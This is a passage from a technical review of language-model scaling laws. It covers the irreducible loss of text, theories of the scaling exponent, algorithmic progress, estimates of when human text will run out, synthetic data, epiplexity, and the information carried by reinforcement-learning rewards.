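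The line between the two parts is less clear than the formula suggests. If the clinic's old letters show that its secretary always writes "Kind regards", the last bit is resolvable too. Majumdar reserves the other part for matters with no right answer even in principle, such as taste in creative writing. But when a model predicts existing text, somebody chose each word, and enough information about the writer might reveal more of those choices. The division explains why the floor moves but not where it is, and Majumdar acknowledges that the ceiling on reliability cannot be observed directly.

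The most readily available information for predicting running text is the earlier part of the document. Shannon thought the entropy per character levelled off after about 100 characters of context. Wolfgang Hilberg, who proposed the hypothesis that Dębowski builds on, thought the same data fitted a curve that keeps falling in proportion to one over the square root of the context length. Entropy per character would then drop tenfold between 100 and 10,000 characters and eventually approach zero.

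The measurements by Scheibner and colleagues fall between these views. On web text, the loss per character kept falling as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off, but it fell much more slowly than Hilberg's rule suggests. Wikipedia articles showed a similar decline. Poems were harder to predict, and their loss seemed to level off. About half of the decline in the models' uncertainty came from a growing share of tokens that they could predict with near certainty, and the rest came from a slight fall in uncertainty about the other tokens.

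The decline could in theory reflect how these particular models handle long passages. To check, Scheibner and colleagues counted how often pairs of characters occurred at each distance, without using a model, and found weak but real correlations across thousands of characters. Some of this may come from topic alone, since an article about cricket uses cricket words throughout. But topic could explain the whole effect only if identifying it made the text so predictable that less than half a bit of uncertainty remained per character.

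The floor of 0.593 applies to 512-byte contexts, so a model that can read a whole report could go lower without contradicting the estimate. It could also be further from its own floor than Kimi is, if it makes poor use of the extra text. There is some sign of this in the one model, out of four, that Scheibner and colleagues trained themselves. Its loss at short contexts soon came close to its final value, while its loss at long contexts improved much more slowly. Some of the remaining reducible loss may therefore lie in connections between distant parts of a document, which a test with short contexts would miss.

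### What OpenAI can say about its own floor

Even OpenAI, which has far better data on its models than outside researchers do, does not know the lowest loss they could reach. Jakub Pachocki writes in OpenAI's post on perplexity that the company does not expect a loss of zero to be possible and does not know the inherent entropy of its test data. OpenAI measures these losses per token of its own code, so they don't belong in the table of estimates for English.

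Without knowing the lowest possible loss, we can't tell how much of the reducible loss OpenAI has eliminated. Between GPT-4 and a recent model, its models' loss fell from about 0.91 to about 0.76. If the lowest possible loss is 0.3, that drop is a quarter of GPT-4's reducible loss. If it is 0.6, the drop is nearly half, and if it is 0.7, more than two thirds. These two losses aren't enough to determine which value is right.

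In the same post, Pachocki sets out OpenAI's expectation that leaps in intelligence will be larger near the floor. This is partly arithmetic, because the same fall in loss is a larger share of what remains. The larger claim is that the last improvements require the most understanding. The slow progress on long contexts that Scheibner and colleagues observed fits this claim, since using a detail from many pages earlier may well take more understanding than spelling does. But arbitrary facts are also slow to learn, and a codebase is full of them, including the names programmers gave their files. A model could lower its loss by memorising them without becoming much more capable.

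The claim is also hard to test while the lowest possible loss is unknown, because loss could be falling more slowly either because the model is close to that limit or because training is improving more slowly. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. If the entropy of its codebase were above 0.70 at the context length it uses, no model could reach that range.

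## Whether the data or the method sets the rate of improvement

The exponent of the scaling law determines how quickly models approach the lowest possible loss, and knowing that loss would not reveal the exponent. If the text fixes the exponent for every learner, better methods can reduce the compute needed for training, but the compute needed for each further gain will keep growing at the same rate. If the method matters too, a new design could change that rate. Dębowski's theorem gives only a maximum for the exponent, and the measured values fit it poorly. A later theory predicts the exponent from two statistics of text, while other work suggests that model design and the choice of training examples also affect it.

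### Lower curves and steeper curves

A better method can lower the scaling curve, cutting the reducible loss by the same proportion at every scale, or it can steepen the curve, so that its advantage grows with scale. Suppose that with an old method a hundredfold increase in compute halves the reducible loss, roughly as in the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues. Suppose also that one new method removes a fifth of the reducible loss at every scale, and another steepens the curve by raising its exponent from 0.15 to 0.20. The last two columns of the table show how many times more compute the old method would need to match each new one.

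| Relative compute | Old method | Lowered curve | Steeper curve | Saving, lowered | Saving, steeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 4.4 times | None |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 4.4 times | 4.6 times |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 4.4 times | 22 times |
| 1,000,000 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 4.4 times | 100 times |

The two new methods have the same loss at a relative compute of 100, so a comparison at that scale alone could not tell them apart. Halving the loss again still takes 100 times as much compute on the lowered curve, but 32 times as much on the steeper one. The text could have fixed the old exponent if new methods only lower the curve, but not if a method steepens the curve on the same text.

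### From fading correlations to an exponent

Cagnetta and colleagues first consider how far back a model can learn to use earlier words, given the amount of text it was trained on. The word "umbrella" makes "rain" more likely soon afterwards, and very slightly more likely 20 tokens later. A model can learn the weaker connection only if there is enough training text to distinguish it from coincidence.

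They measure such connections by counting how often each pair of tokens occurs n tokens apart and comparing this with how often it would occur if the tokens were unrelated. The strongest pattern in these counts fades with distance as n^−β. (Hoffmann and colleagues use β for a different exponent.) In a text of P tokens, chance produces apparent connections of order 1/√P, and the same scaling holds in coin tossing. A coin that lands heads 51 per cent of the time is hard to tell from a fair one after 100 tosses, because chance typically shifts the share of heads by 5 percentage points. After 10,000 tosses chance typically shifts it by only half a point, and the bias begins to show.

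A connection at distance n is therefore detectable when n^−β is larger than 1/√P, give or take a constant. Solving for n gives the greatest distance at which the model can make use of earlier tokens:

n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

In TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, β is 0.88. Ten times as much text therefore makes this horizon 3.7 times as long.

The other statistic is how much a longer context helps. Uncertainty about the next token falls toward a minimum as the context grows, and the part above the minimum shrinks as n^−γ. In TinyStories γ is 0.325, so a horizon 3.7 times as long cuts that part by 35 per cent. Putting the horizon into this second law gives the scaling law for data:

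reducible loss ∝ (P^(1/(2β)))^−γ = P^(−γ/(2β))

The derivation still needs one assumption, because a model may also use the tokens within its horizon poorly. If the resulting errors shrink as P^−δ, the slower process eventually dominates, and the exponent is the smaller of δ and γ/(2β). Cagnetta and colleagues assume that δ is larger. They expect this to hold for some deep networks but to fail for shallow ones, and for models that simply count short sequences, because the number of possible contexts grows too quickly with context length. In this account, a poor method can have an exponent below γ/(2β), but once δ exceeds that value, making better use of the tokens within the horizon lowers the curve without steepening it.

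### How far the tests reach

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula by training models from scratch on different amounts of TinyStories and of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The observed ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Fading of correlations, β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Benefit of context, γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
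| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Observed, five smallest amounts of data | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Observed, all amounts used in the fit | 0.149 to 0.175 (12 points) | 0.147 to 0.161 (8 points) |

This is an impressive match for a formula with no parameter adjusted to fit the learning curves. The theory's main assumption, that errors within the horizon shrink faster than the overall loss, also held in TinyStories for contexts of up to 12 tokens.

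Some of the inputs are less certain than the match suggests. Nobody can count all possible long contexts, so the researchers estimated γ from the losses of trained models. Models of quite different designs gave similar curves, which makes it more likely that γ describes the text rather than the model. But the WikiText value comes from only three points. The theory also predicts that loss curves for different context lengths merge into one when suitably rescaled. For a LLaMA-style model on TinyStories, they merged best with β at about 0.65. With that β, the formula gives an exponent of 0.25, but the model's overall loss still followed the original prediction of about 0.185.

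Another difficulty is that the main fits do not subtract a floor from the loss. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) found in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that leaving it out can understate an exponent by more than a factor of two. Cagnetta and colleagues compared slopes of total loss, but their derivation concerns the loss above the floor. Both slopes may therefore be too low, which would help explain why they are well below the 0.28 that Hoffmann and colleagues found with a floor in their formula. A floor could also explain why the estimated exponent for TinyStories falls as the fit includes larger amounts of data. Cagnetta and colleagues expect some flattening anyway, once the horizon approaches the longest context a model can read.

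The experiments were also small, with GPT-2-style models of 98 million to 600 million parameters and horizons of only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. With the TinyStories value of β, extending a horizon from 30 tokens to 100,000 would take about 1.6 million times as much text. In WikiText, the correlations already fade at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, so if the theory is right, the exponent should change once models have enough data to use more distant tokens. The models also had enough parameters and training that data was the only constraint, but developers usually divide their compute differently.

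Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that the statistics of the text alone set a fundamental limit, but they also give a reason to doubt this. In artificial languages with a simple hierarchical grammar, transformers behave as the theory predicts, but convolutional networks do better. A convolutional network applies the same pattern detectors at every position, so it can reuse what it learns at one position at all the others. The researchers don't know whether anything similar would work for natural language. Still, the example shows that the horizon does not bound every learner, so the formula does not establish an information limit in the strict sense.

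### Power laws without power-law text

If scaling laws come from power laws in language, they should disappear when the data has none. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on a random walk among 8,192 points joined by about 53,000 random links. Each step follows a randomly chosen link from the current point, so the next move depends only on that point, and correlations fade exponentially, much faster than any power law. The loss still followed a power law, with an exponent of about 0.75 for data and 1.03 for parameters. For data, the best exponential fit had about 24 times the squared error of the power-law fit.

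A longer horizon offers no benefit in this experiment, so the power law must come from errors within the horizon, which Cagnetta and colleagues assume are unimportant for language. A power-law scaling curve is therefore no evidence that the text's long-range structure caused it. The method also seems to matter here, because the transformers approached the floor more slowly than a much simpler method could have. A program that counted how often each move occurs would eventually approach it with a data exponent of 1.

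Barkeshli and colleagues then trained models on three artificial texts that were progressively closer to real language. They generated the first using only the frequencies of adjacent token pairs, and the other two using small transformers with one and two layers. The parameter exponent fell from 0.98 for the token-pair text to 0.55 for the one-layer text and about 0.50 for the two-layer text, so the data affects this exponent when the model stays the same. The data exponent changed little. It was 0.55, 0.47 and 0.46 for the three artificial texts, and 0.51 for real web text. This is hard to reconcile with a theory that derives the data exponent from long-range structure, because the token-pair text has almost none. However, the trained models read only 50 or 100 tokens at a time, and most had only two layers.

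Training technique may also steepen the curve. Maximal update parameterization adjusts the initial weights and learning rates so that wider networks keep learning useful features. With it, the parameter exponent on web text was about 0.5, compared with 0.35 for standard training. Barkeshli and colleagues call this preliminary, and the standard runs also used longer contexts and larger batches, so the parameterization may not explain the whole difference.

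If the result holds for large models, it would matter even if the text did fix the data exponent. When developers divide compute between parameters and data in the best proportion, the reducible loss falls with compute at an exponent of pd/(p + d), where p is the exponent for parameters and d is the exponent for data. With the 2022 values of 0.34 for p and 0.28 for d, halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute. Raising p to 0.5 would reduce that to about 48 times, with no change in how much the model learns from each token. However high p rose, halving the loss would still take at least about 12 times the compute, because d would still limit the rate of improvement.

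### How networks represent what they learn

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) attributes the benefit of larger models to how networks store information. A model represents each token or concept as a direction in a space with a fixed number of dimensions, called the model's width. A few thousand dimensions must represent more than fifty thousand tokens, as well as abstract concepts.

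One option is to give each of the most common features its own dimension and ignore the rest. The loss then depends on how often the ignored features occur. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as 1/i^1.2, the loss falls as width to the power −0.2, so doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13 per cent. The same reasoning applies to Dębowski's toy language, where a learner with limited memory keeps the most common facts.

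The other option is superposition, in which a network stores all the features in overlapping directions that partly interfere with each other. When many directions share a space, their typical squared overlap is about one divided by the width. Doubling the width therefore halves the loss from interference, unless the feature frequencies are very uneven. In a small artificial model, Liu and colleagues switched between the two options by changing a training setting. With frequencies like those above, switching to superposition on the same data raised the exponent from about 0.2 to about 1.

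Real language models appear to have made this switch already. In four families of open models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the measured exponent for width was 0.91 ± 0.04. For the Chinchilla models it was 0.88. Their parameter count grows roughly as width to the power 2.5, so a width exponent of 0.88 corresponds to a parameter exponent of about 0.35, close to the value that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted. If this explanation is right, the parameter exponent comes largely from the geometry of overlapping directions, which is a feature of the method.

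The theory does not predict how loss falls with more data, and it covers only part of what a network does. Models also have to relate the tokens in a passage to each other, a task that depends on the number of layers. Liu and colleagues expect this task to matter more above 70 billion parameters, where developers have mostly added depth. They consider it inefficient to make models even wider, and suggest that training methods encouraging superposition could let smaller models match larger ones.

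Bi and Calhoun (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws*, reach a more general conclusion about representations. They study kernel regression, which fits a function using a fixed set of features. Some combinations of features vary a great deal across the data and others very little. If the variance of the i-th combination falls as i^−b, the excess error falls with the number of examples at an exponent of

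2s / (2s + 1/b)

where s measures how smooth the target function is. With s at 0.5, the exponent is 0.67 when b is 2 and 0.80 when b is 4. (The paper's printed assumption has i^(−1/b), but its formula needs i^−b.) Learning is faster when a few combinations hold most of the variance.

In this theory, a change of representation that only rotates the features and stretches or shrinks them by limited factors leaves b the same, so it can lower the learning curve but not steepen it. In an experiment by Bi and Calhoun, such changes barely affected the curve's slope. A representation that concentrates the variance in fewer combinations of features raises b and steepens the curve. Bi and Calhoun describe the exponent as a property of "the data-representation pair, not the architecture". But a deep network learns its own representation, so the architecture and training method help to determine that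 pair. Bi and Calhoun's application of the theory to transformers also rests on assumptions about b that they do not test on large language models. Cagnetta and colleagues expect their theory not to cover kernel methods, because those methods learn the structure of language too slowly.

### Choosing what to learn from

Developers can also change which examples the model learns from. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) analysed a simple classifier that learns the boundary between two categories. Once the classifier has roughly located the boundary, most random examples fall far from it and add almost no new information. The classifier's error falls in proportion to one over the number of examples.

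If the learner trains only on the tenth of the examples nearest the boundary, the error at first falls much faster but then returns to the same power law. Keeping a fixed fraction therefore lowers the error curve without making it steeper in the long run. If the learner instead keeps a smaller fraction as the pool grows (a tenth, then a hundredth, then a thousandth), the error falls at least exponentially, so it no longer follows a power law at all. Similarly, in the melting point case, a system that chose its own experiments needed far fewer of them.

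But the exponential law counts only the examples that the learner keeps, and the pool it chooses from has to grow much faster. So selection saves more training compute than data. Which examples are best to keep also depends on the size of the pool. With little data, it is better to keep easy examples, because the learner has to learn the basics before difficult ones help.

Sorscher and colleagues found better than power-law scaling on three image datasets, including the large ImageNet. They also found that most existing ways of ranking ImageNet examples worked poorly. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods that score each example generally fail when they keep 30 per cent of the data or less, and often do worse than random selection. Since the exponential law depends on keeping an ever smaller fraction of the data, such methods could not produce better than power-law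 scaling.

These results concern image classification. With language, a simple measure of difficulty would also favour random detail, like the thermometer readings in the drug-trial file. A good selection method has to choose text that is hard because the model has something to learn from it, not because it is random.

### Gains that grow with scale

Comparing the transformer with an older design is the most direct test of whether a change of method can steepen the curve for language. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small modern transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. Most of the improvements reduced compute by less than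 a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains over the older design suggested a factor of 21.7, but the combined gain was only a factor of 7.9 because the improvements overlapped.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of several sizes. Reversing the main changes to the transformer since 2017 barely altered the slope of the loss curve, so those changes had lowered the curve without making it much steeper. This supports Ord's view that better algorithms reduce the constant in a power law but don't change its exponent. However, the transformer itself seems to have steepened the curve compared with the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common earlier design that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. An advantage that grows as loss falls is what a steeper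 curve would produce.

Both designs learned from the same kind of text, so the text alone did not set the LSTM's exponent. This is still compatible with the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, because the transformer may have reached the ceiling on the exponent while the LSTM fell short by making poor use of the tokens within its horizon. A design that clearly beat the transformer's data exponent on the same text would be much stronger evidence against a limit set by the text. The design that adds parameters during training does not provide that evidence, because its better exponent is for compute rather than data.

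Gundlach and colleagues also considered how developers changed their division of compute after Chinchilla. The old division became more wasteful as budgets grew, so correcting it helped more at larger scales, although the effect was not a simple change of exponent. When the gains are extrapolated to 2023 compute, the move from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for a factor of 352, the new division for 3.7, and the remaining improvements for 2.6. These multiply to about 3,360, well short of 22,000.

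The estimate for 2023 is a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the estimate is for training runs about a million times larger than the smallest ones in the fit. A small error in either slope would change the result considerably. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and far less time on LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap.

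Progress is harder to measure when the gains from an algorithm grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of transformers that differ only in the compute used to train them. Their efficiency appears to improve by about 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. Some of what looks like steady invention may therefore be the transformer's advantage growing as training compute increases. If compute stopped growing, that part of algorithmic progress would stop too.

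*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme version of this, in which better algorithms bring no benefit until developers have enough compute to use them. It treats the bias toward large scales as conclusively established, which is too strong if most of the evidence comes from models as small as these. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) expects the effect on companies' own estimates to be small, because companies probably measure progress every few months, which leaves little time for compute to grow between measurements. In an example with invented numbers, compute triples over a year, and a measured efficiency gain of about 3.3 times shrinks to 2.5 times when the old and new methods both use the original amount of compute.

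Small experiments can also mislead developers about which ideas are worth pursuing. In the example at the start of this section, the steeper method had no advantage at the smallest scale, so a laboratory that tested it only there would have rejected it. Developers can avoid this by testing new methods at more than one scale. Davidson's proposed calculation requires using the new methods to train models at both the previous model's scale and the current one. If the saving is the same at both scales, the new methods have lowered the curve, but if it is larger at the current scale, they may have steepened it.

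## Whether useful training data is running out, and whether computation can replace it

Whatever sets the exponent, developers can keep moving along a scaling curve only while they have more text to train on. According to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), the supply of web text grows by about 3 per cent a year, while pretraining compute grows about fourfold. If both trends continue, developers will have more compute than they need to train on the available text. Further progress will then depend on whether models can learn more from existing text or developers can use the spare compute to generate new data.

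### How much human text there is

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimated the stock of public text from the size of the web. In their 2024 revision, they put Google's index at about 250 billion pages, with about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token. They allowed for uncertainty in each number and got a median estimate of 510 trillion tokens. The table gives this and their other estimates, with images and video converted into equivalent text tokens.

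| Source | Trillions of tokens | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Web pages that search engines index | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |
| Images | 300 | Not given |
| Video | 1,350 | Not given |

Villalobos and colleagues judged that between 10 and 40 per cent of deduplicated web text was worth using for training, but they thought that training on good text more than once could multiply its value by 3 to 5. The two adjustments nearly cancel, leaving an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

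The largest training sets held 10 to 15 trillion tokens at the time and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. If that trend continued, a single training run would use the whole stock in about 2028, with a likely range of 2026 to 2032. The run would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP if its developer followed the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Developers who train smaller models on more text, to make them cheaper to run, would use up the stock about a year sooner.

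These dates have held up fairly well, though nobody seems to have improved on them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) still gives a range of 2026 to 2032, alongside claims by leading researchers that the best human text has already run out. The compute of recent models allows a rough check. At 20 tokens per parameter, a pretraining run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as much as xAI used for all of Grok 4's training in 2025, would need about 41 trillion tokens, or a tenth of the effective stock. Using the whole stock would take a hundred times the compute, which puts the date three to five years after 2025, between 2028 and 2030, depending on how fast compute grows.

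Finding more human text would not delay the shortage by much, because demand grows so quickly. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that private messages and closed social platforms could bring the total to about 3 quadrillion tokens, but even if privacy law allowed their use, this would delay the shortage by only a year and a half. Ten million people writing full-time would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. New web pages are also a poorer source of human text than they used to be. Stanford HAI cites research by the firm Graphite that found AI had generated over half of newly published online content from January 2025.

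### Reading the same text again

The simplest response to a shortage is to train on the same text repeatedly. According to Villalobos and colleagues, a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues found that repetition could make up for losing up to three quarters of the text. Under the study's fitted formula, the benefit of further repetition fades, and even unlimited repetition is worth no more than 3 to 15 times as much text.

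Kim and colleagues found that loss eventually rises if training on the same text continues, although that formula predicts that it will keep falling, ever more slowly. They gave their models only 200 million tokens of web text and as much compute as the models could use. After too many passes, a model with 300 million parameters began to memorise the text, and its loss on unseen text rose. Larger models didn't help much. One with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after the researchers tuned the number of passes for each. Muennighoff and colleagues had also seen loss rise in some runs, but left most of those runs out of their fit.

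Kim and colleagues then increased weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly toward zero at each training step and so discourages a model from memorising accidental details of its training text. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With stronger weight decay, loss fell steadily as models grew, toward an estimated limit of 3.43. They did better still by averaging the predictions of an ensemble, a group of models trained separately on the same text. Because each model starts from different random numbers, each may pick up patterns that the others miss.

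| Method, with 200 million tokens | Loss | Text the standard method would need to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with the best size and number of passes | 3.75 | 200 million tokens |
| Stronger weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 | 2.3 times as much |
| The same, with an unlimited ensemble | 3.17 | 5.2 times as much |

The last two rows are extrapolations to infinite compute. The best ensemble that the researchers actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters, was equivalent to having 3.75 times as much text. They repeated the comparison with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found nearly the same data exponent, 0.23 to 0.24, for all three methods. The better methods therefore appear to lower the data curve without making it steeper, so a fivefold saving would stay fivefold at any scale. If training sets kept growing 2.4-fold a year, that saving would postpone the shortage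 by just under two years.

Saving data this way takes much more compute. For 200 million tokens, the rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives a model with 10 million parameters. The largest single model had 140 times as many and was trained on the text eight times, so its training took about 1,100 times the compute. A frontier developer who increased the compute of a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run by the same factor would need more than 5 × 10^29 FLOP, several times the largest run that Sevilla and Edelman thought likely by 2030. Frontier companies can therefore achieve only part of this saving in the next few years.

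Extra computation may be more useful where good text is already scarce. Kim and colleagues continued training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models, trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests. A single model trained on the full collection of 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2 per cent.

### What processing cannot add

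Developers could also have models write the missing text. A theorem called the data processing inequality seems to rule this out. Let W be something we want to know about, X some data about it, and Y anything computed from X, with or without the help of random numbers. Then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose a blurred photograph leaves it equally likely that the last digit of a number plate is a 3 or an 8. Software can turn the blur into a crisp 8, but it will be wrong half the time, because no processing of the photograph can recover what the camera missed.

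Text that a model generates can't contain more information about the world than the text it was trained on. This seriously limits the facts that a model can learn from synthetic text. If no document in the training data gives a surgeon's date of birth, a million generated biographies of the surgeon will not supply it.

Synthetic text may still be useful, because a model never absorbs everything in its training text. The inequality limits what Y contains, but a student trained on X and Y together may still get more out of X than its teacher did. Kim and colleagues trained a model with 300 million parameters, had it generate text, and trained a new model of the same size and design on a mixture of the real and generated text. The student had a lower loss than both its teacher and the best model of that size trained on the real text alone. Its loss roughly matched 3.43, the limit they had estimated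 for a single model of unlimited size. One explanation they cite is that a student that imitates its teacher, while also learning from its own random start, behaves like a small ensemble of the two.

The inequality also assumes that Y comes from X alone. If a developer has a model write a hundred programs and keeps the three that pass a set of tests, the selection adds information from the tests. Villalobos and colleagues judged synthetic data most promising where outputs are easy to verify, as in mathematics, programming and games.

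Games are a puzzling case for the theory, however, because programs learn a great deal by playing them. The result of a chess game follows from its moves and the rules, so anyone who has the rules already has, in Shannon's sense, all the information in the result.

### What a learner with limited computation can extract

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) traces this puzzle to an assumption that the learner has unlimited computing power. Given the rules of chess, such a learner could find the best move in any position by following every possible continuation to the end, so a record of games would teach it nothing. People and neural networks can't search that far, so they have to learn which openings work and what a knight is worth. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess using only the rules and games against itself. Its network holds megabytes of what it learned,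 while the rules and the learning algorithm would fit in a much smaller file.

To measure this kind of knowledge, Finzi and colleagues consider all programs that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T. They choose the program P that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and the second term is the average surprise left over when it predicts the data. The length of the best program is the epiplexity of the data, meaning the structure that a learner with that much time can extract. The leftover surprise is what looks random to that learner, whether or not it really is.

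Nobody can search through all programs, so the researchers estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simpler method is to add up how far the loss was above its final value at each point in training. If the loss averages 2.3 bits per token over a million tokens and ends at 2.0, the estimate is 300,000 bits. The loss never falls on random digits, so the estimate is zero. A simple repeating pattern also scores low, because the model learns it almost at once.

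Researchers tested whether computation can create useful training data by using cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch on or off according to a rule about each cell and its two neighbours. They ran three equally short rules for 48 steps from random starting rows, then trained language models to predict the last row from the first. Rule 15 makes simple patterns, which the models learned quickly. Rule 30 makes patterns that look like noise, and the models learned nothing. Rule 54 makes small moving shapes that collide in regular ways, and the models kept improving as they trained. Computation had created something to learn in only one of the two complicated cases, so a developer can spend a lot of money generating synthetic data from which a model learns nothing.

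The order of the data can also matter. Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of online chess games, putting the final position either after the moves or before them. Shannon's information is the same in both orders. Working out the position from the moves is mechanical, but recovering the moves from the position requires some understanding of how the game might have gone. Models trained with the position first had a higher loss but also higher epiplexity. After further training, they matched the other models on chess puzzles and were much better at judging which side was ahead.

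Predicting ordinary text well may similarly require abilities that its writers did not use to produce it. A crime novelist can choose the murderer first and then plant the clues, but a model that predicts the murderer's name has to reason from the clues, as Ilya Sutskever has pointed out.

Language had the highest epiplexity of the natural data that Finzi and colleagues examined, and images had the lowest. In one set of small photographs, over 99 per cent of the information was effectively random detail. If this holds more widely, the 1,350 trillion tokens of video in the table of stocks are much less useful for training than the same number of tokens of text.

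High epiplexity doesn't guarantee that what a model learns will help with any particular task. The simpler method of estimating epiplexity also usually gives a value several times higher than the more rigorous one. The theory implies a limit on how far computation can replace data. For a fixed body of text that follows a scaling law like that of Hoffmann and colleagues, epiplexity stops rising once compute is no longer the constraint. Its maximum grows with the number of tokens D as D^(1−β). With their β of 0.28, ten times as much text holds only about five times as much learnable structure, but no amount of compute can extract that extra structure from the original text. Simulations, games and proofs avoid this limit because they generate new examples, although a model can learn from them only about what their rules describe.

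### When models learn from models

Training on text that models wrote without such rules or checks can make later models worse, which researchers call model collapse. Suppose one sentence in a thousand contains a certain rare word, and a developer trains a new model only on a thousand sentences generated by the old one. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them contains the word. If none does, the new model will not learn it, and neither will any later model trained in the same way. Rare words disappear one after another, so the text becomes steadily more uniform. This is an example of the data processing inequality, because each generation can lose information about the original text and none can recover it.

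Keeping the original text in the training data prevents this kind of loss, because every new model is trained on the rare word again. Stanford HAI recounts that early research found models could collapse when synthetic data replaced real data, and that later work found they did not if real data stayed in the mixture. Kim and colleagues also mixed real text with generated text and avoided collapse. The growing share of AI writing on the web is therefore manageable for companies that have kept older collections of text, but it is a more serious problem for knowledge of recent events, which no older collection covers.

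Avoiding collapse is much easier than replacing human text. Stanford HAI finds no definitive evidence that synthetic data can fully make up for a shortage of real data in pretraining. In some studies, mixing synthetic and real data made training five to ten times faster, but the final models were no better than those trained on real data. Models trained only on synthetic text have done well mainly when they were small or had narrow tasks. Kim and colleagues' student model beat its teacher, but they compared it only with models that had the same 200 million real tokens, so the result doesn't show that synthetic data can replace additional real text. Synthetic data has a better record after pretraining, including in reinforcement learning, where a program can often check the answers.

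### How much a pass or fail can teach

When reinforcement learning scores each attempt only as a pass or a fail, and the model passes with probability p, the result carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is at most 1 bit, however many thousands of tokens the model wrote. Someone who had the starting model, the tasks, the random numbers and the list of passes and failures could repeat the training and arrive at the same final model. The list of results is therefore all the information that the checker contributed.

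*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used a common method that makes rare successes even less informative. The model attempts each mathematics problem 16 times, and the developer compares each score with the average of the 16. If every attempt fails, or every attempt passes, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. The last column of the table shows how often this would happen if the attempts were independent.

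| Chance of passing | Bits per attempt | Groups of 16 with no lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1.00 | 0.003 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 0.47 | 19 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 0.08 | 85 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 0.01 | 98 per cent |

In pretraining, by comparison, Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.94 nats, or 2.8 bits, per token, so 30,000 tokens of text carry about 84,000 bits of surprise. An attempt of the same length with a 1 per cent chance of passing would yield about a millionth as much. Toby Ord has similarly argued that reinforcement learning is on the order of a million times less efficient than pretraining for the compute it uses.

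But most of the surprise in pretraining teaches the model nothing, because it comes from choices that nobody could have predicted. By the 2022 formula, Chinchilla's loss during training averaged about 0.09 bits per token above its final value. The simpler method of estimating epiplexity, which gives a fairer comparison, therefore implies that the model extracted only about 2,700 bits of structure from every 30,000 tokens. That is 2,700 times the most that a single pass-or-fail result can provide, and about 34,000 times the average such a result provides when the success rate is 1 per cent. Pretraining's advantage is still very large, but about 30 times smaller than the raw count suggests.

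The bits also differ in value. Much of what a model learns in pretraining is irrelevant to any given user, while a score on a programming task directly measures what the developer wants. If pretraining has already given a model a thousand ways of approaching a problem, ten bits are enough to pick out the best. This may be why fairly small amounts of reinforcement learning have had large effects. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek used only 3.75 per cent as much compute for the reinforcement learning of R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, as for its pretraining. But choosing among existing approaches takes much less compute than learning new ones, so reinforcement learning may not remain this efficient.

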